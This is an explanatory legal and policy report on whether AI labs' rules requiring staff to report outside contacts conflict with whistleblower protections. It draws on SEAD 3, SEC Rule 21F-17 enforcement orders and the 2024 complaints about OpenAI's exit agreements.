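# Contact-Reporting Rules at AI Labs and the Protection of Whistleblowers

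## What contact-reporting rules ask and what whistleblower law protects

A contact-reporting rule requires employees to tell their employer about certain approaches from, or dealings with, people outside the company. The United States government imposes one on everyone who holds a security clearance. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, also have reasons to want one, because their trained models and research methods attract foreign intelligence services. Whistleblower law covers some of the same conversations. It protects people who report wrongdoing or danger to certain recipients, many of them outside the company, from punishment by their employer. An engineer's email to a regulator can fall under both, so whoever drafts the rule has to decide whether the engineer must report the email to the company.

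### Why employers want the reports

Intelligence services tend to recruit slowly and disguise what they are doing. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, described the usual methods in a report on how labs can protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. The recruiter looks for someone who has access and some weakness or influence, then meets that person through work, at a conference or online, using a false identity and an attractive business or academic proposal. The recruiter may pay the employee a fee for trying out a demo product, or may ask for a small favour, such as a copy of one file, and then threaten to expose the employee for doing it.

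The employee may notice nothing wrong at any of these steps, so a rule that covers only suspicious contacts would miss many of them. The security team can compare reports from different employees. A consultant's offer of a paid phone call to one researcher is unremarkable, but if the same consultant has written to five people on the team that trains the next model, the security team can see the pattern and warn the rest of that team. Reporting a stranger's first message also matters because the employee has nothing to hide until they have copied the file.

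RAND also points out that a recruiter need not reveal whom he works for, so he can fit his story to the employee's convictions. He can talk about transparency to someone who thinks the lab should be more open, or describe a scheme that would supposedly slow AI down to someone who thinks it is moving too fast. This is a warning by analogy, since RAND's examples of recruited and planted insiders come mostly from intelligence services and the military, and none come from an AI lab. If the warning is right, a recruiter might well present himself as a journalist, a safety researcher or a sympathetic official, the sort of person a real whistleblower looks for. That makes the rule hard to draft. If it exempts every contact with a public-interest purpose, a recruiter can avoid being reported by claiming such a purpose, but if it covers all of them, it also covers protected contacts, meaning communications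 with an outsider that are, or prepare, a report the law protects.

### The government's model

A lab that wanted a template for contact-reporting rules would probably start with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), known as SEAD 3. It applies to government employees, contractors, consultants and grantees who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position. The Federal Register's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) put all cleared contractor personnel under a single plan for SEAD 3 reporting, so an AI lab employee who holds a clearance through a government contract must already file these reports. The directive does not require them from her colleagues without clearances.

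Every clearance holder must report private foreign travel, any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service, and any attempt to coax, blackmail or entice someone into giving up classified information. They must also report continuing ties with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and any exchange of personal information with a foreign national, but not casual conversations in public. Those with Top Secret access must report foreign bank accounts, foreign property, marriages and any foreign flatmate who stays more than 30 days as well. All clearance holders must report colleagues who show signs such as unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse or an unwillingness to comply with rules. An unfriendly manager could interpret the last of these broadly enough to include a dissenter.

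Under SEAD 3, people report to the head of the agency that sponsors their clearance, or to a designee, before the activity if possible and otherwise as soon as possible after it starts. Someone who fails to report can lose the clearance. At a private contractor, a colleague reads the report first. The University of Central Florida's *Standard Practice and Procedures*, written for organisations with cleared staff, directs reports to a Facility Security Officer whom the organisation's senior management appoints. That officer investigates each report of adverse information, passes on only what he or she has verified, and keeps the file from anyone without authority to see it. If a lab copied SEAD 3 for its uncleared staff, there would be no sponsoring agency, so reports would go only to the employer.

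Under the media clause, a clearance holder must report a contact only if the media seek classified information, or other information that the law specifically bars from disclosure, whether or not they get it. A reporter's questions about bad management or an unclassified safety problem do not trigger the duty, and contacts that form part of the job are exempt. The report gives the date, the outlet, the representative's name, the nature and purpose of the contact, whether classified or legally barred information came up, and the current status. Summaries can easily omit the condition about what the media seek. The *SEAD3 Reporting Desktop Aid for Cleared Industry*, a table from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, has a row that reads only "Media Contact", with a yes at both the Secret and the Top Secret level. An employee who read nothing else would think she had to report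 every call from a newspaper.

The directive's definition of "media" excludes federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments. No other heading in SEAD 3 lists contact with an American regulator or lawmaker, so a clearance holder who writes to one does not have to report it under the directive, although agency heads may add their own requirements. The definition does cover anyone who produces information for the public on national security topics, which is broad enough to include a think tank or a newsletter author.

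SEAD 3 has no clause exempting whistleblowers' protected contacts from its duties. The nearest thing is an instruction to agency heads to include appropriate protections for privacy and civil liberties, so any protection a cleared whistleblower has must come from other laws. The lack of an exemption matters less in the media clause, which covers only information that is classified or that some law bars from disclosure. A lab has no ready-made equivalent of that limit. If it writes "confidential" where the directive has "classified", the lab decides what is confidential, and the clause covers almost anything an employee might tell a reporter.

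### What is known about the labs

No frontier lab is known to have published a contact-reporting rule. Labs may well have such rules in handbooks and security training, but outsiders cannot check how broad they are or whether they contain an exemption clause. A rule might appear in the safety framework that SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires every large developer to post online. According to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*, that framework must cover the security of model weights.

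The public record does contain advice, proposals and questions. In 2024 RAND listed insider-threat programmes among its urgent priorities for frontier labs, and judged that labs had not yet fully carried out the measures on that list. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, likewise advises firms in its *Issue Brief* to run programmes that detect insider threats. A company can run such a programme without a contact-reporting rule, so neither piece of advice shows what labs require.

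A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It sorts protections for research know-how into five levels, each meant to hold off a stronger attacker. At level 4, staff with access to the most sensitive know-how would disclose to an insider-risk team all relationships that could present conflicts or a risk of coercion. Level 4 also includes a surveillance programme that combines building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings, and the content and metadata of communications. Level 2 includes policies that let staff report security concerns without fear of reprisal, and because each level includes the ones below it, a level-4 lab would have these policies too. The entry on relationships leaves open whether an employee's dealings with a journalist or a regulator's investigator count as a conflict that she must disclose.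 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each degree of protection would take, and warn readers not to use the levels as a compliance checklist.

Vetting has had more attention than contact reports. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), the SL5 Standard for AI Security, which addresses the most capable state attackers, proposes vetting, monitoring and access controls that become stricter as access increases. In Just Security's own version, most foreign employees would face only a check of their status and of screening lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test models for cyber or mass-casualty weapons capabilities, would also have their "substantive contacts" with certain countries reviewed, such as regular travel, business ties, or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's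 safeguards would face still stricter vetting. These reviews concern ties to foreign states and would not cover a call to an American regulator, so they are much easier to reconcile with whistleblower law than a rule about outsiders in general.

The federal government has offered to help with the vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop security partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, a period that ended in early October. These partnerships could include help with personnel vetting. The memorandum does not mention contact reports or whistleblowers. According to Just Security, federal help would have a practical advantage. California law gives employees the right to request a copy of a background report that an outside firm compiles for their employer,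 which is hard to reconcile with the secrecy of counterintelligence work. Federal agencies could keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation about access.

On 29 April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about Chinese espionage. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces the standard text of the letter. The senators cited a former Google employee whom a jury had convicted earlier that year of stealing information about the company's AI development, though they did not claim that a contact report would have stopped him. They asked how each company vets staff, detects insider threats and monitors people in privileged roles, how many Chinese nationals it employs, and whether it would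 notify the government of a theft. Answers were due by 26 May. None of the nine questions concerns whether staff must report their outside contacts, or how a company avoids monitoring employees who speak to Congress.

### What a protected disclosure is

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law forbids an employer to punish an employee for making. No single American statute covers all such reports. Each statute defines who may report, what they may report and to whom, and which forms of retaliation are prohibited.

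Whistleblower law normally protects employees. Some statutes also cover contractors, and some single out certain jobs, as SB 53 does with staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The disclosure must concern something like a breach of the law, a fraud on investors or a serious danger to the public, not a disagreement about product strategy. The employee usually needs reasonable grounds for her belief, but not proof. Disclosures to a government agency are typically protected, and those to a manager or through an internal channel often are too, but protection for disclosures to lawmakers and journalists is less consistent. The employer may not retaliate by dismissing or demoting the employee, taking away her equity or otherwise harming her because she made a protected disclosure, or because the employer thought she had. Some rules also forbid employers to impede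 disclosures, as Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission does for communications with its staff about possible securities violations.

Protection requires all of these conditions. The law may protect an employee who sends a set of facts to an agency but not one who sends the same facts to a reporter.

Few employees begin with a finished disclosure. They first call a lawyer or ask an agency whether it handles their kind of concern. Such protected contacts come early, and a contact-reporting rule is also meant to work early, so the rule and the protection conflict when the employee has achieved the least for the risk she is taking. An employer can punish an employee for speaking only if it knows or suspects who spoke, and a contact report gives it the name.

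### Four forms of the duty

The burden a contact-reporting rule places on an employee depends on what she has to do and when. The strictest form is a consent clause, which bars her from speaking until the employer agrees. Under SEAD 3, for example, clearance holders planning private foreign travel must submit an itinerary and, with some exceptions, wait for approval. A duty of advance notice requires her to tell the employer before the contact but gives the employer no veto. Most planned activities in the directive fall into this category. A duty to report afterwards doesn't restrict the contact but requires an account of it later. For example, a traveller who makes an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico must report it within five business days of returning. Lawyers would treat both of these duties as notice clauses that differ in timing. The lightest requirement, on paper, is a duty to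 answer when asked. Under the University of Central Florida procedures, for example, the security officer contacts a traveller after a trip to find out whether anything irregular happened.

Suppose an engineer who runs safety tests at a lab believes her employer has given a regulator false results. One evening she emails the regulator from her personal account to ask whom she should talk to.

Under a consent clause, she could not have sent that email without first telling the company that she wanted to write to the regulator, probably explaining why, and waiting for an answer. If the company had refused, she would have had to choose between staying silent and breaking the rule. Even if it had agreed, it would have learned her name and her complaint before the regulator did.

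Under an advance-notice rule, she can send the email even if the company objects, but she must tell the security team first. The company then learns the recipient and the date, and has time to cut off her access to the test results she meant to describe or to have a manager ask her to reconsider.

If the rule requires an employee to report contact afterwards, the email can arrive before she reports it. She then has perhaps five days to fill in a form. If the lab has copied the fields from SEAD 3's media report, she enters the date, the agency, the official's name, and the purpose and current status of the contact. That gives her employer a fairly full account of an inquiry that the regulator may not even have opened.

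If she only has to answer when asked, the email causes her no trouble until somebody asks. The question might come in a yearly questionnaire, or from a security officer who is looking for the source of a leak and questioning her team one by one. She can tell the truth and identify herself, or refuse to answer and draw attention. If she lies, she breaks the rule in a way that appears unrelated to the regulator, and the company can give the lie as its reason for dismissing her.

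## Checking a reporting rule against SEC Rule 21F-17

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares and other investments, has penalised companies for imposing duties that look much like those in consent clauses and notice clauses. None of those companies was an AI lab, and none had written its clause to catch spies. But the SEC objected to what the clauses required of employees, so its objections apply fairly directly to labs.

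The SEC relied each time on Rule 21F-17, which took effect in August 2011 under the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform act. *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), gives the rule's text. Paragraph (a) begins, "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with the SEC's staff "about a possible securities law violation". Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a communication counts as impeding it. The one exception is for agreements that protect certain information about a lawyer's representation of a client. Under paragraph (b), once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff may talk to her without the consent of the company's lawyers.

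### What counts as impeding

The SEC can find that a rule violates Rule 21F-17 without showing that it silenced anyone. The SEC's first case over restrictive wording in confidentiality agreements was against KBR, a Houston engineering firm (SEC, 2015). In the settlement order, *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), the SEC acknowledged that it knew of no employee whom KBR had prevented from contacting it and no occasion on which KBR had enforced the clause. It found a violation anyway, because the clause threatened employees with dismissal if they talked without permission. A lab therefore gains little by pointing out that it has never disciplined anyone under its contact-reporting rule.

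The words "no person" also cover privately held companies. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced a settlement with one of them, Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska. *Think Because You Are a Private Company*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, put its workforce at 236. Monolith's separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award, the share of the penalties that the SEC pays to people whose information leads to a large enough case. Monolith had not restricted contact with the SEC. CFO Dive reported that 22 people had signed. The company paid $225,000, or about $10,000 for each agreement. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*, a note from a firm that represents whistleblowers, Monolith was the first private company outside the brokerage and investment-advice business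 to face a charge under the rule.

### Clauses that require permission

KBR's investigators had witnesses sign a form containing the clause before interviews about suspected misconduct. Witnesses accepted that they were "prohibited from discussing any particulars regarding this interview", or its subject matter, without prior authorisation from the law department. The form did not mention regulators, and its stated purpose was to protect the integrity of the review. Company policy did not require investigators to use the form. KBR paid $130,000 and agreed to try to contact every employee in the United States who had signed it since August 2011 and tell them that they did not need anyone's permission to approach a government agency.

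The closest precedent for a contact-reporting rule is probably the case against Guggenheim Securities, a New York broker-dealer, because the firm's clause applied to current staff and covered contact itself. The SEC (2021) found that from 2016 to 2020 the firm's compliance manual forbade employees from contacting any regulator without prior approval from the legal or compliance department. Staff signed an acknowledgement of the manual when they joined and every year after that, and slides in the annual training repeated the ban. As with KBR, the SEC knew of no one the firm had stopped from contacting a regulator. Guggenheim paid $208,912 and received a censure (a formal reprimand).

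Both of these clauses require consent, and the SEC did not consider in either order how often the company would have given it. A lab rule requiring the security team's approval before staff speak to "any government official" would be much the same as Guggenheim's clause. It would make no difference if the rule appeared only on a training slide.

A lab can presumably still decide who speaks to the SEC on its behalf. Guggenheim's section on regulators originally covered how employees should handle regulators' inquiries to the firm, and the SEC objected only to the ban the firm later added.

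### Clauses that require notice

BlueLinx Holdings, a building products distributor with about 1,700 employees, used several forms of severance agreement. Most barred departing employees from sharing confidential information unless the law compelled them to, and even then they had to notify the company or get its consent. From mid-2013, new agreements required employees who were legally compelled to disclose information to notify the legal department in writing, early enough for the company to seek a protective order. These agreements also let employees file complaints with the SEC but made them waive any award. About 160 people signed them.

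The SEC's *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc.* (2016) explains what was wrong with requiring notice. Because the clause did not exempt communications with the SEC, an employee had to choose between identifying herself to the company as a whistleblower and risking her severance pay. That reasoning applies almost unchanged to an advance-notice rule at a lab. If the engineer who knows about the false test results has to tell the security team before she writes to the SEC, she must either identify herself or risk losing her job.

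BlueLinx paid $265,000, but its agreements also forbade voluntary disclosure and took away awards. The SEC came closer to penalising notice alone in February 2023, when it settled with Activision Blizzard, the video-game company. Activision's separation agreements allowed truthful statements in connection with a complaint to an agency, but required the former employee to "notify the Company of a disclosure obligation or request within one business day" of learning of it. The SEC found that agreements signed between 2016 and 2021 broke the rule by requiring this notice. The law firm Sidley pointed out in its *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2023) that Activision had prohibited nothing, whereas earlier cases involved more obvious obstacles, such as express restrictions on talking to agencies.

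One commissioner, Hester Peirce, dissented. In *The SEC Levels Up* (2023), she argued that a duty to notify the company concerns only communications with the company, so it cannot impede communications with the SEC. The former employee could start or continue talking to the agency whether or not Activision knew. Another provision of the agreement stated that nothing in it prevented her from communicating with the SEC. Peirce also objected that her colleagues had found only that the clause "undermines the purpose" of the rule, which is to encourage reports. In her view, the rule forbids impeding reports, and many things might discourage a report without impeding it.

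This is the best argument a lab has for a notice clause, and a court might accept it. Its weakness is that a clause can impede reporting without preventing it. An employee who knows that her employer will learn of her call within a day has a good reason not to make it. The SEC had already explained this in the BlueLinx order. Peirce had a stronger point when she complained that the Activision order did not explain it.

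### Reporting afterwards and answering when asked

Sidley described Activision's clause as an "after-the-fact requirement", but the deadline ran from the moment the former employee learned of a request, so she might well have had to notify the company before answering the SEC. The SEC did not address, in any of these orders, a duty that begins only after the conversation ends, such as a rule giving staff five business days to file a form. The Activision order is strong but not conclusive evidence that the SEC would object to that too.

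The wording that companies adopted to satisfy the SEC suggests the same. Under KBR's new form, employees need not notify the company that they "have made" a report. Guggenheim's revised manual covers anyone who "intends to make or has made" one, so it requires no notice before or after. BlueLinx had to promise a clause preserving its employees' right to communicate with agencies and give them documents without notice to the company. A lab that wanted employees to tell it afterwards would be asking for notice that all three companies gave up.

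None of the KBR, BlueLinx, Guggenheim and Activision orders closely matches a duty to answer when asked, but the SEC has penalised companies for seeking the same information in other ways. In 2023 CBRE, a commercial property company, paid $375,000 because it had made separation pay conditional on departing employees stating that they had not filed a complaint about it with a federal agency. Anyone who had complained to the SEC had to sign a false statement or give up the pay. The SEC's 2017 case against the bank HomeStreet also involved the bank's attempts to find out who had spoken to the agency.

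A yearly security questionnaire that asks about all outside contacts has a different purpose from CBRE's clause and does not make severance pay depend on the answer. But if it has no exemption, an employee who has contacted the SEC must still reveal that or give a false answer. No order in this group settles whether such a general question breaks the rule. It would be much harder for the company to defend putting the same question to one employee it suspects of having called the SEC.

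### The argument that a security rule is not aimed at regulators

A lab accused of breaking Rule 21F-17 would probably reply that its contact-reporting rule exists because intelligence services approach researchers under false identities, and that it covers regulators only because it covers everyone. The lab might add that an employee who reports a call from an SEC investigator loses nothing, since the security team will look at the name and close the file.

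Guggenheim's ban was similarly general. It applied to "any subject matter", including routine business such as an employee's registration with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's own regulator. A ban this broad does not seem designed to silence whistleblowers, but the SEC still found that the firm had broken the rule wilfully. In securities enforcement, "wilfully" means only that the firm knew what it was doing. The firm did not have to know that it was breaking a rule or intend to silence anyone.

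The lab could still argue that Guggenheim's manual named regulators, while its own rule refers only to "outsiders". The KBR and BlueLinx cases make that argument weak. Neither company's confidentiality clause singled out the SEC, and KBR had a respectable reason for wanting its interviews kept confidential. The fault in both cases was that the general wording covered the SEC and made no exception for it.

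An exemption clause in a lab's code of conduct will not reliably override a security handbook that contradicts it. Guggenheim's parent company had a code of conduct that also applied to Guggenheim's staff, and from July 2016 it stated that no company policy was intended to prohibit reports to a government agency, "with or without prior notice to the Company". That wording was good, but Guggenheim's own manual required employees who found two policies in conflict to follow the more restrictive one, which was the ban.

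An exemption that covers only answers to official inquiries will not be enough to satisfy Rule 21F-17. J.P. Morgan Securities asked retail clients to sign confidentiality agreements when it paid them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) describes how the agreements let clients respond to the SEC but not contact it voluntarily. A contact-reporting rule that exempts only "responses to lawful requests" would likewise leave out an employee who writes to the agency first.

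The security argument has some merit, because a recruiter could pose as an SEC investigator, and a lab that exempted every such contact might never hear of him. But Rule 21F-17 protects communications with actual SEC staff, so it does not stop a lab from asking employees to report impostors or telling them how to confirm with the SEC that an investigator is genuine. The lab would have to let employees do the checking themselves, because requiring them to report calls so that the security team could verify the callers would disclose every genuine call as well.

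### When an AI safety concern is also a securities matter

Rule 21F-17 protects a conversation about AI safety only if the employee's concern involves a possible violation of the securities laws, usually deception of investors. The main anti-fraud rule applies when someone, in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, knowingly or recklessly makes a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important. It covers private companies too. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that people were making by hand.

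Suppose again that the engineer's lab has sent a regulator false test results. If the same results appear in a presentation to investors, she has a securities concern as well as a safety one. She also has both if the lab has told investors that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and she knows that it skipped the tests on the latest one. If the lab has told them only that it takes safety seriously, her securities concern is much weaker, because courts tend to treat statements that vague as ordinary promotion. If it has described the danger accurately to investors and released the model anyway, she may have an urgent safety concern but no securities violation to report.

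Omitting a fact can also mislead investors if it leaves another statement half true. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors user data might be misused when it knew that a developer had already misused it. A lab would be making a similar mistake if it warned investors that thieves "could" steal its model weights when somebody had already stolen them.

The Activision order may also matter to labs that file public reports. Most of the case concerned disclosure to investors rather than whistleblowers. The SEC found that Activision had warned investors it might struggle to keep skilled staff, but had no system for bringing complaints of workplace misconduct to the people who decided what the company should disclose. By the same reasoning, a public company that lists unsafe AI among its risks might need to collect its engineers' safety complaints. Peirce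 thought the SEC's reasoning had no clear limit, and no court has to extend it to AI. Still, the order gives an engineer at a public company some basis for thinking that the SEC could be interested in how her employer handles safety complaints.

She does not have to be sure of any of this before she contacts the SEC, because the rule refers to a "possible" violation. Engineers seldom see what their company tells investors, and she may make a first call partly to find out whether the SEC has an interest. Under an exemption limited to "securities matters", she would have to decide that by herself before calling.

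The distinction between safety and securities complaints matters less to the person drafting the rule than to the engineer. A duty to report all contact with government officials covers contact with the SEC about securities violations, so it would break Rule 21F-17 even at a lab where every complaint so far had concerned biological weapons.

### The limits of the rule, and Digital Realty v. Somers

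Rule 21F-17 covers only communications with the SEC's staff. A contact-reporting rule that exempted only the SEC would comply, even if it still required employees to report calls to a state attorney general, a member of Congress or a newspaper. Companies that settle usually go further. KBR's new form also names the Department of Justice, Congress and agency inspectors general, and BlueLinx's covers federal, state and local agencies. Other laws determine whether a lab must do the same.

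The SEC enforces the rule, so an employee who objects to a clause has to persuade the agency to act, as whistleblowers tried to do in 2024 when they complained about OpenAI's agreements. Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers* notes that the Dodd-Frank Act separately lets whistleblowers sue an employer who retaliates against them. An employee who wins can recover double her lost pay, but the Supreme Court limited this remedy in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018).

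Paul Somers, a vice-president at a real-estate company, reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC, and the company dismissed him. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank, because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC. In 2020 the SEC changed its rules to match, and required the person to have provided the information in writing before the retaliation.

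An advance-notice rule exposes an employee to this gap. If the engineer tells her security team on Monday that she intends to write to the SEC on Wednesday, and the company dismisses her on Tuesday, she has reported only to her employer. Obeying the rule has put her in much the same position as Somers. Even if she had already emailed the SEC, that might not protect her if she only asked whom she should talk to, since the email would have given the agency no information about a violation. The lab might still have broken Rule 21F-17 by requiring the notice, but a penalty for that goes to the Treasury and does not restore her job.

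The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an older law on corporate fraud, does protect employees who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor. It applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities and in some circumstances to their contractors. An employee who faces retaliation must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. An engineer at Google or Meta could use the law, but one at a privately held lab would generally have to rely on state law or on statutes written for AI.

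### Penalties and enforcement since 2025

J.P. Morgan's $18 million penalty was the largest of its kind when the SEC imposed it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *JPMorgan’s ‘Eye-Opening’ Penalty Signals SEC Whistleblower Focus* (2024). Activision paid $35 million, but that also settled the charge over its disclosure controls. In the J.P. Morgan order, Rule 21F-17 was the only violation, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Says Language in JP Morgan Affiliate Release Agreements Violates Whistleblower Protections*. The other four penalties, against KBR, Guggenheim, Monolith and BlueLinx, were between $130,000 and $265,000. A large lab could easily pay any of these amounts, and it might be more embarrassed by writing to everyone who had signed the clause to say they had always been free to talk to the SEC.

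All six companies settled, so no court ruled on the SEC's reading of the rule in these cases. KBR, Guggenheim, BlueLinx, Monolith and J.P. Morgan settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the KBR and BlueLinx orders state that the findings bind nobody else. Some lawyers doubt that the SEC had the authority to adopt so broad a rule. An article in the National Law Review cites one decision in which a federal court in New York rejected a version of this argument. A lab that raised the argument again would be helped by the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended judicial deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

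The SEC enforced the rule again in January 2025, against the investment firm Two Sigma. Most of the case concerned the firm's failure to fix weaknesses in its computer models that it had known about for years. The SEC also found that Two Sigma had required departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, much as CBRE had.

That order came in Gary Gensler's last days as chairman, so it is poor evidence of how his successors would treat a notice clause. Paul Atkins took over in April 2025, and a Commission closer to Peirce's view might well not bring a case like Activision's. It would have less reason to tolerate a consent clause, because Peirce's dissent rested on Activision's former employees being free to talk. The rule had not changed by June 2026, when the eCFR still carried the words the SEC had quoted against KBR eleven years earlier.

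In any case, a lab would be unwise to draft its rule around one SEC chairman's priorities, because the SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty and a contact-reporting rule can stay in a handbook for longer than that. BlueLinx was still using agreements without an adequate exemption five years after Rule 21F-17 took effect. Its 2013 revision, which added a sentence about the SEC, had made the agreements worse.

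## What the 2024 complaints said about OpenAI's agreements, and what OpenAI changed

In 2024, OpenAI employees brought similar objections to the SEC. They complained about confidentiality and exit agreements rather than a security rule, but they also alleged that OpenAI required staff to tell the company about their communications with government regulators. OpenAI has since changed its exit papers and published a policy on outside reports, so a drafter can compare the employees' objections with the company's current wording.

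### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign (quoted in Willison, 2024). According to Vox, the agreement forbade them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Vox thought this equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

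Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, refused to sign the exit papers when he resigned. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* reported that the documents he had signed on joining still restricted what he could say. A contact-reporting rule also binds people while they work for the company, so a lab could rewrite all its exit papers without changing the rule.

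OpenAI backed down within a week. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Neowin reported a leaked message in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019. Altman said he had not known about the provision, but Gizmodo reported a few days later that Vox had obtained documents that put equity at risk and that he and other executives had signed.

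On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. In a statement quoted by Quartz, it also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause bound both sides. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees, so some presumably remained bound.

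Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity would be a poor defence under Rule 21F-17, as the KBR case shows.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of its thirteen signatories, eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously.

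The signatories argued that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They also thought ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments. A company would not ban criticism about risk or punish it by withholding vested benefits. It would set up a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would also let employees raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process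 existed, employees should try it first.

A notice clause is incompatible with an anonymous process for reaching regulators, because the employee must tell the company about the contact even if the regulator keeps the employee's name secret. The letter also asked for more than Rule 21F-17 provides, because it covered concerns raised with independent organisations and the public.

### The complaint and the letter to the SEC's chair

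The complaint to the SEC came from "one or more" current or former employees, whose names remain confidential. Their lawyer explained in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) that his firm had first filed a formal complaint asking the SEC to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements and any misconduct that the agreements might have intimidated employees out of reporting. On 1 July the firm sent a follow-up letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, urging an immediate investigation.

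The Washington Post reported on the letter on 13 July. Senator Grassley's office also gave the Associated Press a copy and said legally protected whistleblowers had provided it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The complaint itself, with the agreements attached as exhibits, remained confidential.

Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, repeated the letter's list of four violations in a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024).

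The first allegation was that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for disclosing securities violations to the SEC. An employee who told the SEC that OpenAI had deceived its investors would be disparaging the company.

The second was a clause that, according to the letter, required employees to get the company's prior consent "to disclose confidential information to federal authorities". The letter cited the KBR, BlueLinx and Guggenheim orders. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) summarised the letter as alleging that the agreements prohibited employees from communicating with the SEC about violations. The allegation listed in the letter is a little narrower because it concerns confidential information, but an engineer would find it hard to describe false test results to the SEC without revealing confidential information.

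The third was that OpenAI required employees to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the lawyers believed the agreements broke securities law. This matches Vox's account of an exit agreement whose existence people could not acknowledge. An employee who obeyed such a term could not show the agreement to the SEC to ask whether it was lawful.

The fourth was that employees had to give up compensation that Congress intended for whistleblowers, the same fault the SEC had found at BlueLinx and Monolith.

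The letter also alleged that employees had to notify OpenAI of their communications with government regulators. Nicodemus, the editor-in-chief of Compliance Week, included this allegation in his summary of the letter, although it was not one of the four listed violations.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, and to fine the company for each improper agreement. They also wanted OpenAI to tell all past and current employees about the violations and about their right to go to the SEC. They acknowledged that OpenAI appeared to be making changes but still argued for a penalty, noting that the SEC had penalised KBR even though KBR agreed to amend its form.

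### Why the notice allegation matters most for a reporting rule

A contact-reporting rule need not affect an employee's right to criticise the company or collect an award, but it requires her to tell her employer whom she has spoken to, which is what the notice allegation was about. An ordinary confidentiality agreement can impose the same duty even if nobody drafting it was thinking about spies. This suggests that a security team could easily write that duty into a handbook and consider it harmless.

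The allegation is the nearest precedent from a frontier lab, but a weak one. Neither KKC nor Nicodemus quoted the clause, so it is unclear whether employees had to give notice before or after speaking, how soon they had to give it, and whether the duty covered a first inquiry. No regulator publicly found that the clause existed or broke the rule. The SEC's orders against BlueLinx and Activision are better authority on the law. The OpenAI letter is evidence that employees of a frontier lab, or at least their lawyer, saw a duty of notice as an obstacle serious enough to raise with the SEC's chair.

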